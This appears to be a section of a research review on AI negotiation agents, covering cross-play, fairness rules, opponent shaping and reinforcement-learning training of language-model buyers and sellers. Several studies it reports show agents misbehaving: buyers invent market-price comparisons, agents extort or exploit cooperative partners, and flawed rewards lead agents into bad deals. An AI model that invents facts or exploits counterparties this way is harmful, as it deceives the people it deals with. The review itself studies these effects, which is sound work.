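De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace the low earnings to a mismatch between training and use. One of the policy's inputs measures how well its other negotiations are going, which should help it decide when to hold out. During training the policy had only one negotiation at a time, so this input never changed. In the tournament it had several at once, but the researchers kept the input at its training value to avoid giving the policy unfamiliar numbers. The policy therefore never learned to use its alternatives as leverage. In one negotiation the researchers examined, the shipper's version of the policy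 opened by offering about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the carrier accepted at once.

The reward may also have contributed. For a failed negotiation, the original policy received 0 and the new policy received −0.5. The new policy also received −0.15 if the shipper agreed on a price but chose a rival. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues reject the reward as an explanation because both policies earned more for a better price. But penalties can still encourage low prices. Suppose a carrier's reward for winning is x, which is 0 at its lowest acceptable price and 1 at its target price, and its chance of winning is 1 − x. Without a penalty, its expected reward is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. With a penalty of 0.15 for losing, the best price falls to x = 0.425, and with a penalty of 0.5 it falls to x = 0.25.

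The high match rate is not clear evidence for training among rivals either. Two hand-written carriers with no training found shippers 89% to 94% of the time in every market, though both lost money on average in the balanced market. Shippers in this tournament preferred the cheapest carrier, so any carrier that charged little could expect to find a shipper.

The researchers all work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops automated negotiation software for freight. They simulated the market without using real freight prices, and measured each side's match rate and earnings, but not fairness. The carriers' margins do not show their share of the surplus, because the researchers calculated the margins from a reference price for the route, which is higher than the lowest price a carrier could accept.

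## Do separately trained agents reach agreement with each other?

Different owners will often train their agents separately, so an agent may have to bargain with a partner unlike any it faced in training. Researchers test how agents handle this with cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. Self-play scores predict cross-play results poorly because agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits. In Sunder and colleagues' contract experiment, for example, selfish agents from different pairs agreed far less often with each other than with the partners they had trained with.

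### Efficient deals that don't fit together

Suppose two training runs in the three-issue game each settle on an efficient deal. In run X, the first agent takes issues 2 and 3, for payoffs of (5, 3). In run Y, the first agent takes only issue 3, for payoffs of (3, 5). If the first agent from run X meets the second agent from run Y, both demand issue 2, and they get nothing unless one has learned to give way. If the first agent from run Y meets the second agent from run X, neither demands issue 2. They may agree at once on (3, 3), leaving issue 2 unclaimed even though both value it.

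Longer training does not necessarily help separately trained agents reach agreement. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explains that once self-play partners have found one of a game's several equilibria, neither gains by exploring another alone, so they stop generating varied experience. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

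Hand-written rules can be incompatible in the same way. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a creator's agent offers a discount on a licence only after three refusals, but the user's agent walks away after two, so they never agree, even if a discounted licence would benefit both sides.

### When fairness rules disagree

Stastny and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which each competing deal is fair by some reasonable rule. They illustrate it with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose B or S and earn something only if their choices match.

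| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses B | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| First player chooses S | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The utilitarian rule picks B, where the payoffs add up to 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule picks S, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash product is 4 at both, so it can't choose between them unless the players can randomise together. If they share a coin that lands on B with probability p, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and the product is

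(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

The product of the two payoffs is highest, at 4.5, when p = 1/2 and the payoffs are (3, 1.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same outcome, because each player gets three quarters of its maximum payoff.

Both players must see the same coin. If each flipped its own, they would mismatch half the time and average only (1.5, 0.75). Players who meet repeatedly could take turns instead. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) identifies turn-taking as the outcome that is both efficient and fair in a related game, where players must avoid choosing the same action. But separately trained agents would still have to agree on whose turn comes first, because if they start with different options and both alternate, they never match.

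Some choices between efficient outcomes don't cause this problem. If B and S had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing between them with a shared fair coin flip would satisfy every impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which. Impartial rules would also all reject (1, 11) in favor of (15, 10), though both are efficient, because swapping the players gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for the remaining cases, in which designers have trained their agents to follow different but reasonable rules.

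### Four games in self-play and cross-play

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. One was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of its own, and it adds this term to the learner's usual update:

δη [∇θ2 V1]ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2 V2

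V1 and V2 are the expected payoffs of the learner and its opponent, θ1 and θ2 are the weights of their policies, and δ and η are step sizes. The factor ∇θ1∇θ2 V2 measures how a change in the learner's policy would alter the opponent's next step. The factor ∇θ2 V1 measures how much such a step would help the learner. The designer doesn't specify a fairness rule, so the split depends on which policies training converges to.

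The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does need a rule for measuring fairness. It trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise that measure and a punishment policy to minimise the opponent's payoff. During play, the agent compares the opponent's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done, and punishes for a while if it detects a defection. The researchers used either the utilitarian rule or an inequality-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty from the total payoff when one player has recently earned more than the other.

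| Game | How it works | Clash between fairness rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate | No |
| Coin Game | A player gains 1 for any coin and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | No |
| Repeated Bach or Stravinsky | Players choose B or S every round, with the payoffs above | Yes |
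| Bargaining Coin Game | Players must collect some coins together, which benefits one more than the other; each can collect others alone | Yes |

In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, always collecting the shared coin gives the highest total payoff. A rule that accounts for inequality also sometimes lets the player who gains less from the shared coin take a coin alone.

The researchers scored each pair from 0 (complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the fairness rules in use). Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they followed the same fairness rule and sharply when they followed different ones. LOLA agents could fail to cooperate even though they shared an algorithm. In Bach or Stravinsky, some runs settled on B and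 others on S, and agents from mismatched runs earned little when paired.

With tit-for-tat in the bargaining Coin Game, the damage also depends on which agent follows which rule. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 when both agents were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequality-averse. A mixed pair scored 0.12 when the player who gains more from the shared coin was utilitarian, but 0.92 with the rules swapped. The likely reason is that when the inequality-averse partner takes a coin alone to even things up, the utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it. In the swapped pair, the disadvantaged player never tries to take the extra coin.

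The evidence for LOLA in that game is weak. Most runs ended near the egalitarian outcome, so Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as "utilitarian". They also left out runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. In Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded tit-for-tat runs in which the agents trained on the utilitarian rule but learned the egalitarian outcome. These choices make the comparison between rules cleaner, but the scores are not representative of a typical training run.

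### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable fairness rules. They call such an agent norm-adaptive. It works as follows:

1. It starts with one rule from its set.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different rule from the set, it picks a rule from the set again, at random.
3. If its partner's behaviour looks like a defection instead, it punishes.

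Suppose two agents in Bach or Stravinsky accept both rules and pick again at random after every mismatch. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so they lose one round on average, or 5% of a 20-round game. They need to pick at random because if each agent switched to its partner's rule, they would mismatch again. Over many games, the pair would settle on B about half the time and on S the other half, so their average payoffs would come close to the Nash solution of (3, 1.5) without a shared coin.

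In the Bach or Stravinsky experiments, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of rules did not overlap. In the bargaining Coin Game, the mixed pair that had scored 0.12 improved once either agent became flexible.

| Rules the agents accept | Score |
|---|---|
| One only utilitarian, the other only inequality-averse | 0.12 |
| The inequality-averse agent also accepts the utilitarian rule | 0.69 |
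| The utilitarian agent also accepts the inequality-averse rule | 0.91 |
| Both agents accept both rules | 0.91 |

The method assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which negotiators usually keep private. In Deal or No Deal, a partner that insists on getting the hats might be following another fairness rule, value hats highly, or be greedy. An agent that can't distinguish these cases can't tell whether to adapt to its partner or punish it.

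The designer must also list the acceptable rules in advance and program the switching by hand. *ConventionPlay* (2026) instead looks for conventions in a starting population of agents, using a table of how well each pair does together. But it uses a joint score for each pair, so it doesn't address how the two sides should divide the gains.

### The cost of flexibility

A flexible agent accepts whichever rule a stubborn partner prefers. The table shows approximate average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky when each owner can deploy either a flexible agent or one that insists on its preferred outcome.

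| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is flexible | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| First agent insists on B | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each agent earns more by being stubborn when its partner is flexible and by being flexible when its partner is stubborn. In one equilibrium, each owner deploys a stubborn agent a third of the time, and the agents fail to coordinate in one game out of nine.

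Learning agents can be flexible in this sense even if their designers did not intend it. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), an agent that did not change its behaviour when it received no reward got its preferred outcome against every learning agent in a similar game.

Stastny and colleagues argue that the trade-off is fundamental. Suppose the first agent plays its part of an equilibrium at B, and the second plays its part of an equilibrium at S. The first agent can't earn more than 2 on average, because otherwise it would gain by switching to this policy in the equilibrium at S, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can't earn more than 1. The pair gets at most (2, 1), which is inefficient. To do better with partners of both kinds, an agent must adopt a policy that is no longer part of an equilibrium, and this makes it exploitable.

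The pair may do much worse than (2, 1). If each agent treats the other's rule as a defection, both may punish forever. In Bach or Stravinsky, the harshest punishment is to keep playing one's own preferred option, so two agents punishing each other would earn nothing.

### When both sides try to shape the other

LOLA is one of a family of methods, called opponent shaping, for influencing what the other agent learns. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger of Arrogance*, showed that many of these methods approximate the same strategy, in which the agent picks the policy that would earn it the most if its opponent saw that policy and gave the best response. This works well against an opponent that does respond, but two shapers may each act as if the other will give way. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who goes straight earns 1 if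 the other swerves, but each loses 100 if both go straight.

A designer can prevent the crash in Chicken by giving the agents an objective other than their own payoff, but Levi and colleagues found no single objective that worked in every game. Maximising the smaller payoff prevents the crash but doesn't settle Bach or Stravinsky when its outcomes mirror each other. Minimising the gap between the payoffs does settle that game, but it lowers both payoffs because each player randomises separately. With payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players would average only 1.2 each, compared with 2.5 if they both followed the same coin flip.

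Welfare Function Search lets an agent learn which of these objectives earns it the most over repeated episodes with the same opponent. In Chicken, the agent learned to maximise its own payoff against a simple learner. Against another agent using the same method, it switched to a mixture of the other two objectives and avoided the crash. This could help owners whose agents meet often, but not two agents that have only one chance to agree.

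A selfish agent can sometimes do better by adopting a less selfish objective, whatever its opponent does. In one of Levi and colleagues' games, two shapers that each maximised their own payoff both scored −30. When one switched to maximising the smaller of the two payoffs, it scored −11.24 and the other scored −6.24. When both switched, both scored 0.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a simpler update. An action's advantage is how much more the agent expects to earn from it than from its policy's average behaviour in that situation. Instead of its own advantage A1, the learner uses

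A1(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of its past advantages) × A2(t)

Here A2 is the opponent's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β is the weight on the extra term. If the interaction has gone well for the learner so far, the sum is positive and the extra term favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the term favours actions that hurt the opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting policy resembled tit-for-tat.

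Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two agents simultaneously bid between 0 and 5 for each type of item. If the bids for an item add up to more than 5, the agents share it in proportion to their bids. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 for both items, they split each one evenly and earn 3 each. If each bids only for the item it values more, both earn 5.

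Ordinary selfish learners bid high for everything. Agents that maximised the sum of both payoffs cooperated with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid 5. The researchers played 10 training runs of each method against 10 runs of another, so the results don't depend on a single pair. However, training was unstable, and they used each run's best saved version instead of its last.

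The game also lacks the problem that made Stastny and colleagues' agents fail. Values are public, players receive payoffs every round without needing an agreement, and there is an obvious way to cooperate. It is therefore closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to Bach or Stravinsky.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a small language model in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. The table shows average rewards in a similar game, in which each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent.

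| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment, same run | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperative | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Always cooperative | Always greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Always greedy | Always greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The trained agent stopped cooperating with a greedy partner, so it lost little. In another game, the researchers froze the trained agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate because they couldn't earn more by exploiting their partners. But the trained agent exploited partners that cooperated no matter what it did.

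Piche and colleagues always paired trained agents from the same numbered run, so they did not test how agents from different runs play together. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If two owners picked different runs at random, both would get cooperative agents only 54% of the time.

Flexibility can even help agents cooperate, if each can exploit the other's. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against other learners and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Because the agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced, they learned to identify it and adapt during the game. A new learner could then extort such an agent, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents met, they pushed each other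 towards cooperation, and both learned to cooperate.

The learners ended up defecting when they lacked the varied partners or were told whom they faced. The experiment suggests that exploitability need not prevent cooperation when both sides are exploitable. But the agents only had to learn to cooperate, not to choose between outcomes like (4, 1) and (2, 2).

Shaping can also make deals less fair. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model agents could influence opponents that were learning, leading to outcomes that favoured the shaper in some games and to mutual benefit in others.

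### Agreement through shared habits

Separately trained agents can coordinate if they already share a convention. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four older language models in a game like Bach or Stravinsky. Matching on "Opera" gave player A a payoff of 2 and player B a payoff of 1, while matching on "Football" reversed the payoffs. Each pair played 50 rounds with the payoffs visible to both players.

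When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was player A. These outcomes were efficient but favoured player A, whereas taking turns would have given each player 1.5 per round. Opera was also the first option listed, so the models may have chosen it for that reason instead of deferring to player A. When copies of the same model reasoned before choosing, player B began to push for Football and the players coordinated less well.

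If the same model had always been player A, this habit would have looked like bargaining skill. *PieArena* guards against such errors by having each pair of models play both roles and varying which model moves first.

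## Does reinforcement learning teach language models to make fair deals?

Unlike Chang's small networks, which began with near-random offers, a language model starts with habits learned from vast amounts of text and usually from further training as a helpful assistant. It can haggle fluently before anyone trains it to bargain, but it often does so badly. In Hua and colleagues' marketplace negotiations, the untrained buyer opened by offering 96% of its limit on average, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget.

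A language model also argues in words. On each turn, it typically writes private reasoning, a message to the other party and a formal offer that software can read. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program calculates it from the agreed price or terms. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, because no person or other model has to judge the conversation. The model has to learn from this single number which of its many words helped and which hurt.

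### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same negotiation several times, with the same item and the same private limits. GRPO then converts the reward R from each attempt into a score:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

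This score replaces G in the REINFORCE formula for every piece of text the model wrote in that attempt. Suppose four attempts to buy the same lamp earn rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the scores are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the wording and offers of the best attempt more likely and those of the worst less likely. Because the scores compare attempts at the same negotiation, weak tactics don't score well just because the bargain was easy. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the policy.

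As with REINFORCE, the other party's payoff counts only if the designer includes it in the reward.

### A buyer rewarded for its share of the surplus

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train a buyer with 30 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. It haggled over products listed on Amazon, sending at most six messages per negotiation. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software prevented it from selling below cost. If the buyer bought at price P, its reward was

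(B − P) / |B − C|

B is the buyer's private budget and C is the seller's private cost. When B is higher than C, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. When C is higher, no worthwhile deal exists and any purchase earns a negative reward. Failing to agree earns 0. Offering more than the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1.

When payoffs are linear in money, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side half the surplus, which earns the buyer a reward of 0.5. But the reward keeps rising until the buyer gets the whole surplus, so it trains the buyer to seek more than the Nash solution would give it.

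Each training iteration covered 64 products, with eight attempts at each. Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer stopped opening near its budget and learned to start much lower.
2. In iterations 12 to 20, its opening offers were so low that talks often ended in deadlock. A few very cheap purchases offset the failures, so the average reward levelled off.
3. In iterations 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered.
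4. In iterations 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

For example, one bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, said it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30. Both deals created the same surplus of $32.76, but training moved $26 of it from the seller to the buyer and took the price from above the Nash solution of $39.62 to below it.

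The deal rate also rose on 128 products held out of training. The last two columns of the table show each side's average gain as a percentage of the available surplus, calculated by multiplying the deal rate by that side's share. Every negotiation counts equally in these averages.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Buyer's share per deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73% | 24% | 18% | 56% |
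| Trained | 92% | 84% | 77% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 40% | 52% |

Training raised the total gain by 19 points, but the seller's gain fell by 41. Up to about 10 of the 19 points came from the buyer learning not to bid above its budget. Before training, it had done so in 10% of its negotiations, and those bids ended the negotiations.

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training on this task, closed as many deals as the trained buyer and came much closer to an equal split. Its Nash product, the two sides' average gains multiplied together, was 0.21 out of a possible 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the trained buyer and 0.10 for the untrained one. The trained buyer scored higher than the untrained one only because it closed more deals.

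Liu and colleagues attribute the final phase to better persuasion, but they did not test the same offers without the messages. The buyer may instead have learned how far this particular seller would give way. The seller was not a hard bargainer. In the cologne negotiation, it told the buyer that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24.

When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of the deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much, with an average reward of 0.41 compared with 0.18. The study also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share per deal, but both figures cannot be right if failed talks earned nothing. If 0.41 is the average over all talks, the buyer's share per deal was about 54%, close to the Nash split. The tougher seller made the deals more equal, even though the buyer's reward function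 had not changed.

When a model is trained against one fixed opponent, its results are limited evidence of how it will do against others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, proved that in two negotiation games, no single policy is the best reply to every opponent. They also compared seven prompts, including "fairness valuing" and "Tit-for-Tat", and found that none did best against all the others.

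### Finding the right buyer

A seller with several possible buyers can raise the total gain by finding the one who values the item most. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to do this as the seller in three private conversations. It could send at most seven messages in total and three to each buyer.

One buyer had a budget of 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%. All three opened with bids of 25–30% of the list price, so the seller could infer little about their budgets from their first offers. The buyers were copies of one that the same team had already trained to bargain hard. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the profit from selling at the list price, capped at 1. The seller received 0 for no deal and −1 for offering to sell below cost or breaking certain other rules.

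In one negotiation, the seller's cost was $18.75 and the buyers' budgets were $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. Selling to the middle buyer would create a surplus of $7.08, while selling to the richest would create $19.62. The trained seller quoted each buyer the list price of $34.99, then concentrated on the one that raised its bids fastest. It sold to the richest buyer for $32.50, so the seller gained $13.75 and the buyer gained $5.87.

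On held-out products, the deal rate rose from 35.5% to 82.8%, and the share of deals made with the richest buyer rose from 57.1% to 99.5%. The seller therefore reached the most valuable trade in 82% of negotiations, up from 20%. The total gain almost certainly rose, because a selfish seller seeking the highest price was also seeking the buyer with the most to gain.

How the two sides divided that gain is less clear. The seller took 70% of the difference between its cost and the list price, but the richest buyer could pay more than the list price. Calculating the buyers' gains would require each buyer's budget and the price it paid.

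The advantage shrank in a test with five buyers, nine messages, more varied budgets and free opening bids. The trained seller reached a deal in 70.7% of negotiations, compared with 73.7% for the untrained one, but it sold to the richest buyer more often (in 50% of all negotiations, compared with 42%). GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning reached a deal in 92% of negotiations and sold to the richest buyer in 63%. It probably created more total gain than the trained seller, although its average reward was less than half as high (0.24 compared with 0.54).

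*Learning to Sell* (2026) extends the task to a market where one seller offers several products and each buyer can buy at most one. Rewarding the seller for its own surplus again improved both its profit and the matching of buyers to products. Efficiency and self-interest partly coincide in these markets, but neither reward encourages an equal split.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

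*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by the economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, begins with a tournament among five leading models of 2025. Each model played every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the items.

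OpenAI's o3 was the toughest bargainer and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, then conceded enough to close 96% of the possible deals and keep 77% of the surplus. As a buyer, it closed 98% and kept 47%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst on both measures, closing 86% of the possible deals and keeping only 24% of the surplus. Softer bargaining therefore isn't necessarily more efficient. The most even split came when DeepSeek-V3 played itself and the seller averaged 51.5% of the surplus, compared with 67.7% when o3 played itself.

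Tough bargaining can also produce deals that should not happen. When no worthwhile deal was possible, sellers facing o3 still sold at a loss 5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. If an item costs the seller 60 and is worth only 50 to the buyer, selling it loses 10 units of value overall, whatever the price.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO, with eight attempts at each negotiation.

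Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases but usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but erased most of the gain in share. The change was largest for the 14-billion-parameter seller, shown here against GPT-4.1.

| Stage | Deal rate | Seller's share per deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
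| Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% | 59% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 25–34% | 16–24% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% | 59% |

The range after imitation covers the averages for both sizes of seller across five price brackets. Even at the top of that range, the seller earned less than before because it made far fewer deals, though it took a larger share of those it made. Imitation hurt both sides, and reinforcement learning returned them almost exactly to where they began.

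Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for teaching the agent to close too many deals. The surplus part of the reward was the agent's share if a profitable deal closed, and 0 if the talks failed or the agent accepted a loss. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 faces a buyer who will pay no more than 50. The seller should refuse, which earns a reward of 0, but selling at 50 earns the same reward despite losing 10. The agent can therefore gain by closing deals and is never penalized for a bad one.

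The losses fit this explanation. When no worthwhile deal was possible, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss against GPT-4.1 in 4% of talks before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not trained with, the rates were 4%, 0.25% and 6.5%. The larger seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%, so the flaw in the reward did not affect both models equally.

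The zero reward is a less convincing explanation for the fall in share. In the two-party study by Liu and colleagues, a missed deal also earned 0 and a profitable one earned the agent's share. Their buyer still became much greedier. The 14-billion-parameter seller did better by accepting a smaller share, which raised its average gain from at most 34% to 40%.

The smaller model's results as a buyer are harder to explain. Against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the surplus from 22.4% to 40.8% and its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8%, for an average gain of 28% of the surplus. Reinforcement learning then cut its share to 20.4%, so its average gain could be no higher than that even if it closed every deal. The reward for surplus should have discouraged this change. But the rewards for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers were worth up to 1.5 points, compared with at most 1 for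 surplus, and may have led the model to learn those behaviors at the expense of better prices.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for accepting a loss. Liu and colleagues penalized their buyer for exceeding its budget, and after training it did so in only 0.1% of test negotiations.

### Rewards scaled to a reference deal

Price negotiations can't show whether a model has learned to trade one issue for another. Hua and colleagues' August 2026 study, SocialRL, includes three settings where it could:

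- Deal or No Deal.
- CaSiNo, in which two campers divide food, water and firewood.
- A job interview, in which a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of employment.

The other three settings are price negotiations over Craigslist listings, purchases in a simulated marketplace, and meeting scheduling. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained separately in each using proximal policy optimization, which, like Chang's learner, uses a critic instead of comparing a group of attempts.

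In the three multi-issue settings, the reward depends on the agent's payoff z, as a fraction of its maximum, and a reference payoff m for that scenario and role:

reward = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, which makes the reward rise fastest around m.

For Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, m is the agent's highest payoff from any deal that is both Pareto-efficient and envy-free, meaning that neither party would rather have the other's items. Sometimes no single deal gives both parties their reference payoffs. This happens with the earlier pool of one book, two hats and three balls, which the first player values at 4, 0 and 2 points each and the second at 1, 3 and 1. The first player's reference is 10 points, from the deal at (10, 6). The second player's is 8 points, from the deal at (6, 8), which gives it both hats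 and two balls. In the job interview, however, both references come from the deal chosen by the egalitarian rule.

The agent's average score rose in every setting.

| Setting | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| CaSiNo | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Job interview | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Meeting schedule | 0.30 | 0.54 |

All these scores measure the agent's own outcome. Hua and colleagues don't report the partner's payoff or the joint payoff, but some of their results limit what each could be.

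In the marketplace, the buyer's score is its share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal. An average of 0.84 therefore means that at least 84% of the talks ended in a deal and the sellers averaged at most 16% of the surplus. Hua and colleagues say the buyer could already complete purchases before training, so most of its improvement probably came at the sellers' expense.

The scheduling results suggest that the trained agent misses some worthwhile deals. Every scenario had times when both parties were free, but the agent scheduled a meeting in only 74% of scenarios. An agent trained on the marketplace, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the untrained model, scheduled one in 92%. The scoring helps explain the lower rate, because the worst available time for the agent's user scores 0, the same as no meeting. The other party has opposing preferences, so refusing that time deprives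 them of their best outcome without lowering the agent's score.

Joint gains are most plausible in the job interview. The trained agent, playing the worker, secured its preferred workplace in 68–72% of agreements, up from 39%, while conceding on salary and holidays. Such trades could help both sides if the recruiter cared more about salary than the workplace, but otherwise they would help only the worker. Hua and colleagues' software lists every possible deal to find the reference, so it could also calculate the recruiter's payoff and the distance to the Pareto frontier.

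A separate experiment suggests that agents can earn more without understanding their partners' preferences better. Hua and colleagues had the model imitate negotiations in which GPT-5.2 wrote down its guesses about the partner's preferences and next move. The model's average score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 when it imitated the negotiations without these guesses. Across the trained models, higher scores correlated with better predictions of the partner's next move, but hardly at all with better guesses about the partner's preferences. Finding trades that help both sides requires some knowledge of what the partner values, but to score well, an agent that can predict what its partner will accept may only need to find the smallest concession that closes the deal.

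The agents' arguments could also be misleading. After imitation training, Craigslist buyers mentioned market prices in 30% of messages, up from 4%. The setting provided no market data, and Hua and colleagues found that the buyers had made up some of these comparisons.

### A reward for both sides' points

An earlier study varied how much the agents cared about each other's payoffs. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had copies of a language model play Deal or No Deal in English. They kept the higher-scoring conversations, trained the model to imitate them and repeated the process. This is a simpler relative of policy-gradient training. Each player's reward was

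own points + λ × partner's points

With λ = 1 the players cooperate fully, with λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1 any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Training raised scores 14- to 17-fold in self-play and 2.5- to 6-fold in play with people. A player can score at most 10 points, so a selfish model whose self-play score rose at least 14-fold must have averaged less than 1 point at first. Most of its improvement must have come from learning to complete valid deals. The total gain clearly rose, since both sides improve together in self-play, but the increase doesn't show that the model learned to find better trades. With λ = −1, the two rewards always add up to zero, so the average self-play score cannot improve.

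### Did training create value or transfer it?

The table compares agents before and after training. Unless it says otherwise, the results come from the opponents or conditions used in training.

| Trained agent | Total gain | Other party's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' buyer | Rose from 73% to 92% of the surplus | Fell from 56% to 15% |
| Liu and colleagues' seller, three buyers | Almost certainly rose | Cannot be calculated from the reported results |
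| The same seller, five unfamiliar buyers | Unclear: slightly fewer deals, better matched | Cannot be calculated from the reported results |
| Bergemann and colleagues' larger seller, both stages | Rose from 97% to 99% of the surplus | Stayed at 59% |
| Hua and colleagues' marketplace buyer | Unclear: no deal rate before training | At most 16% after training |
| Liao and colleagues' selfish players, self-play | Rose at least 14-fold | Rose equally, since both players were copies |

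The clearest increases in total gain came from completing more deals and, with several buyers, finding a better match. Some weak models completed so few deals before training that rewarding them only for their own gain still raised the total. None of these results shows that the reward itself moved agents toward the Nash split. Liu and colleagues' buyer came close to that split only when a stronger seller resisted.

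Private values make some missed deals unavoidable, so a deal rate below 100% doesn't prove that training failed. Measuring the total gain precisely requires both sides' payoffs in every negotiation, including failed talks and loss-making deals. The deal rate and one side's average share aren't enough, because missed deals may be worth more or less than completed ones. For multi-issue negotiations, researchers would also need to report how far the deals were from the Pareto frontier before and after training. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a worker who wins a better workplace found a trade that also suits the recruiter or just bargained harder.
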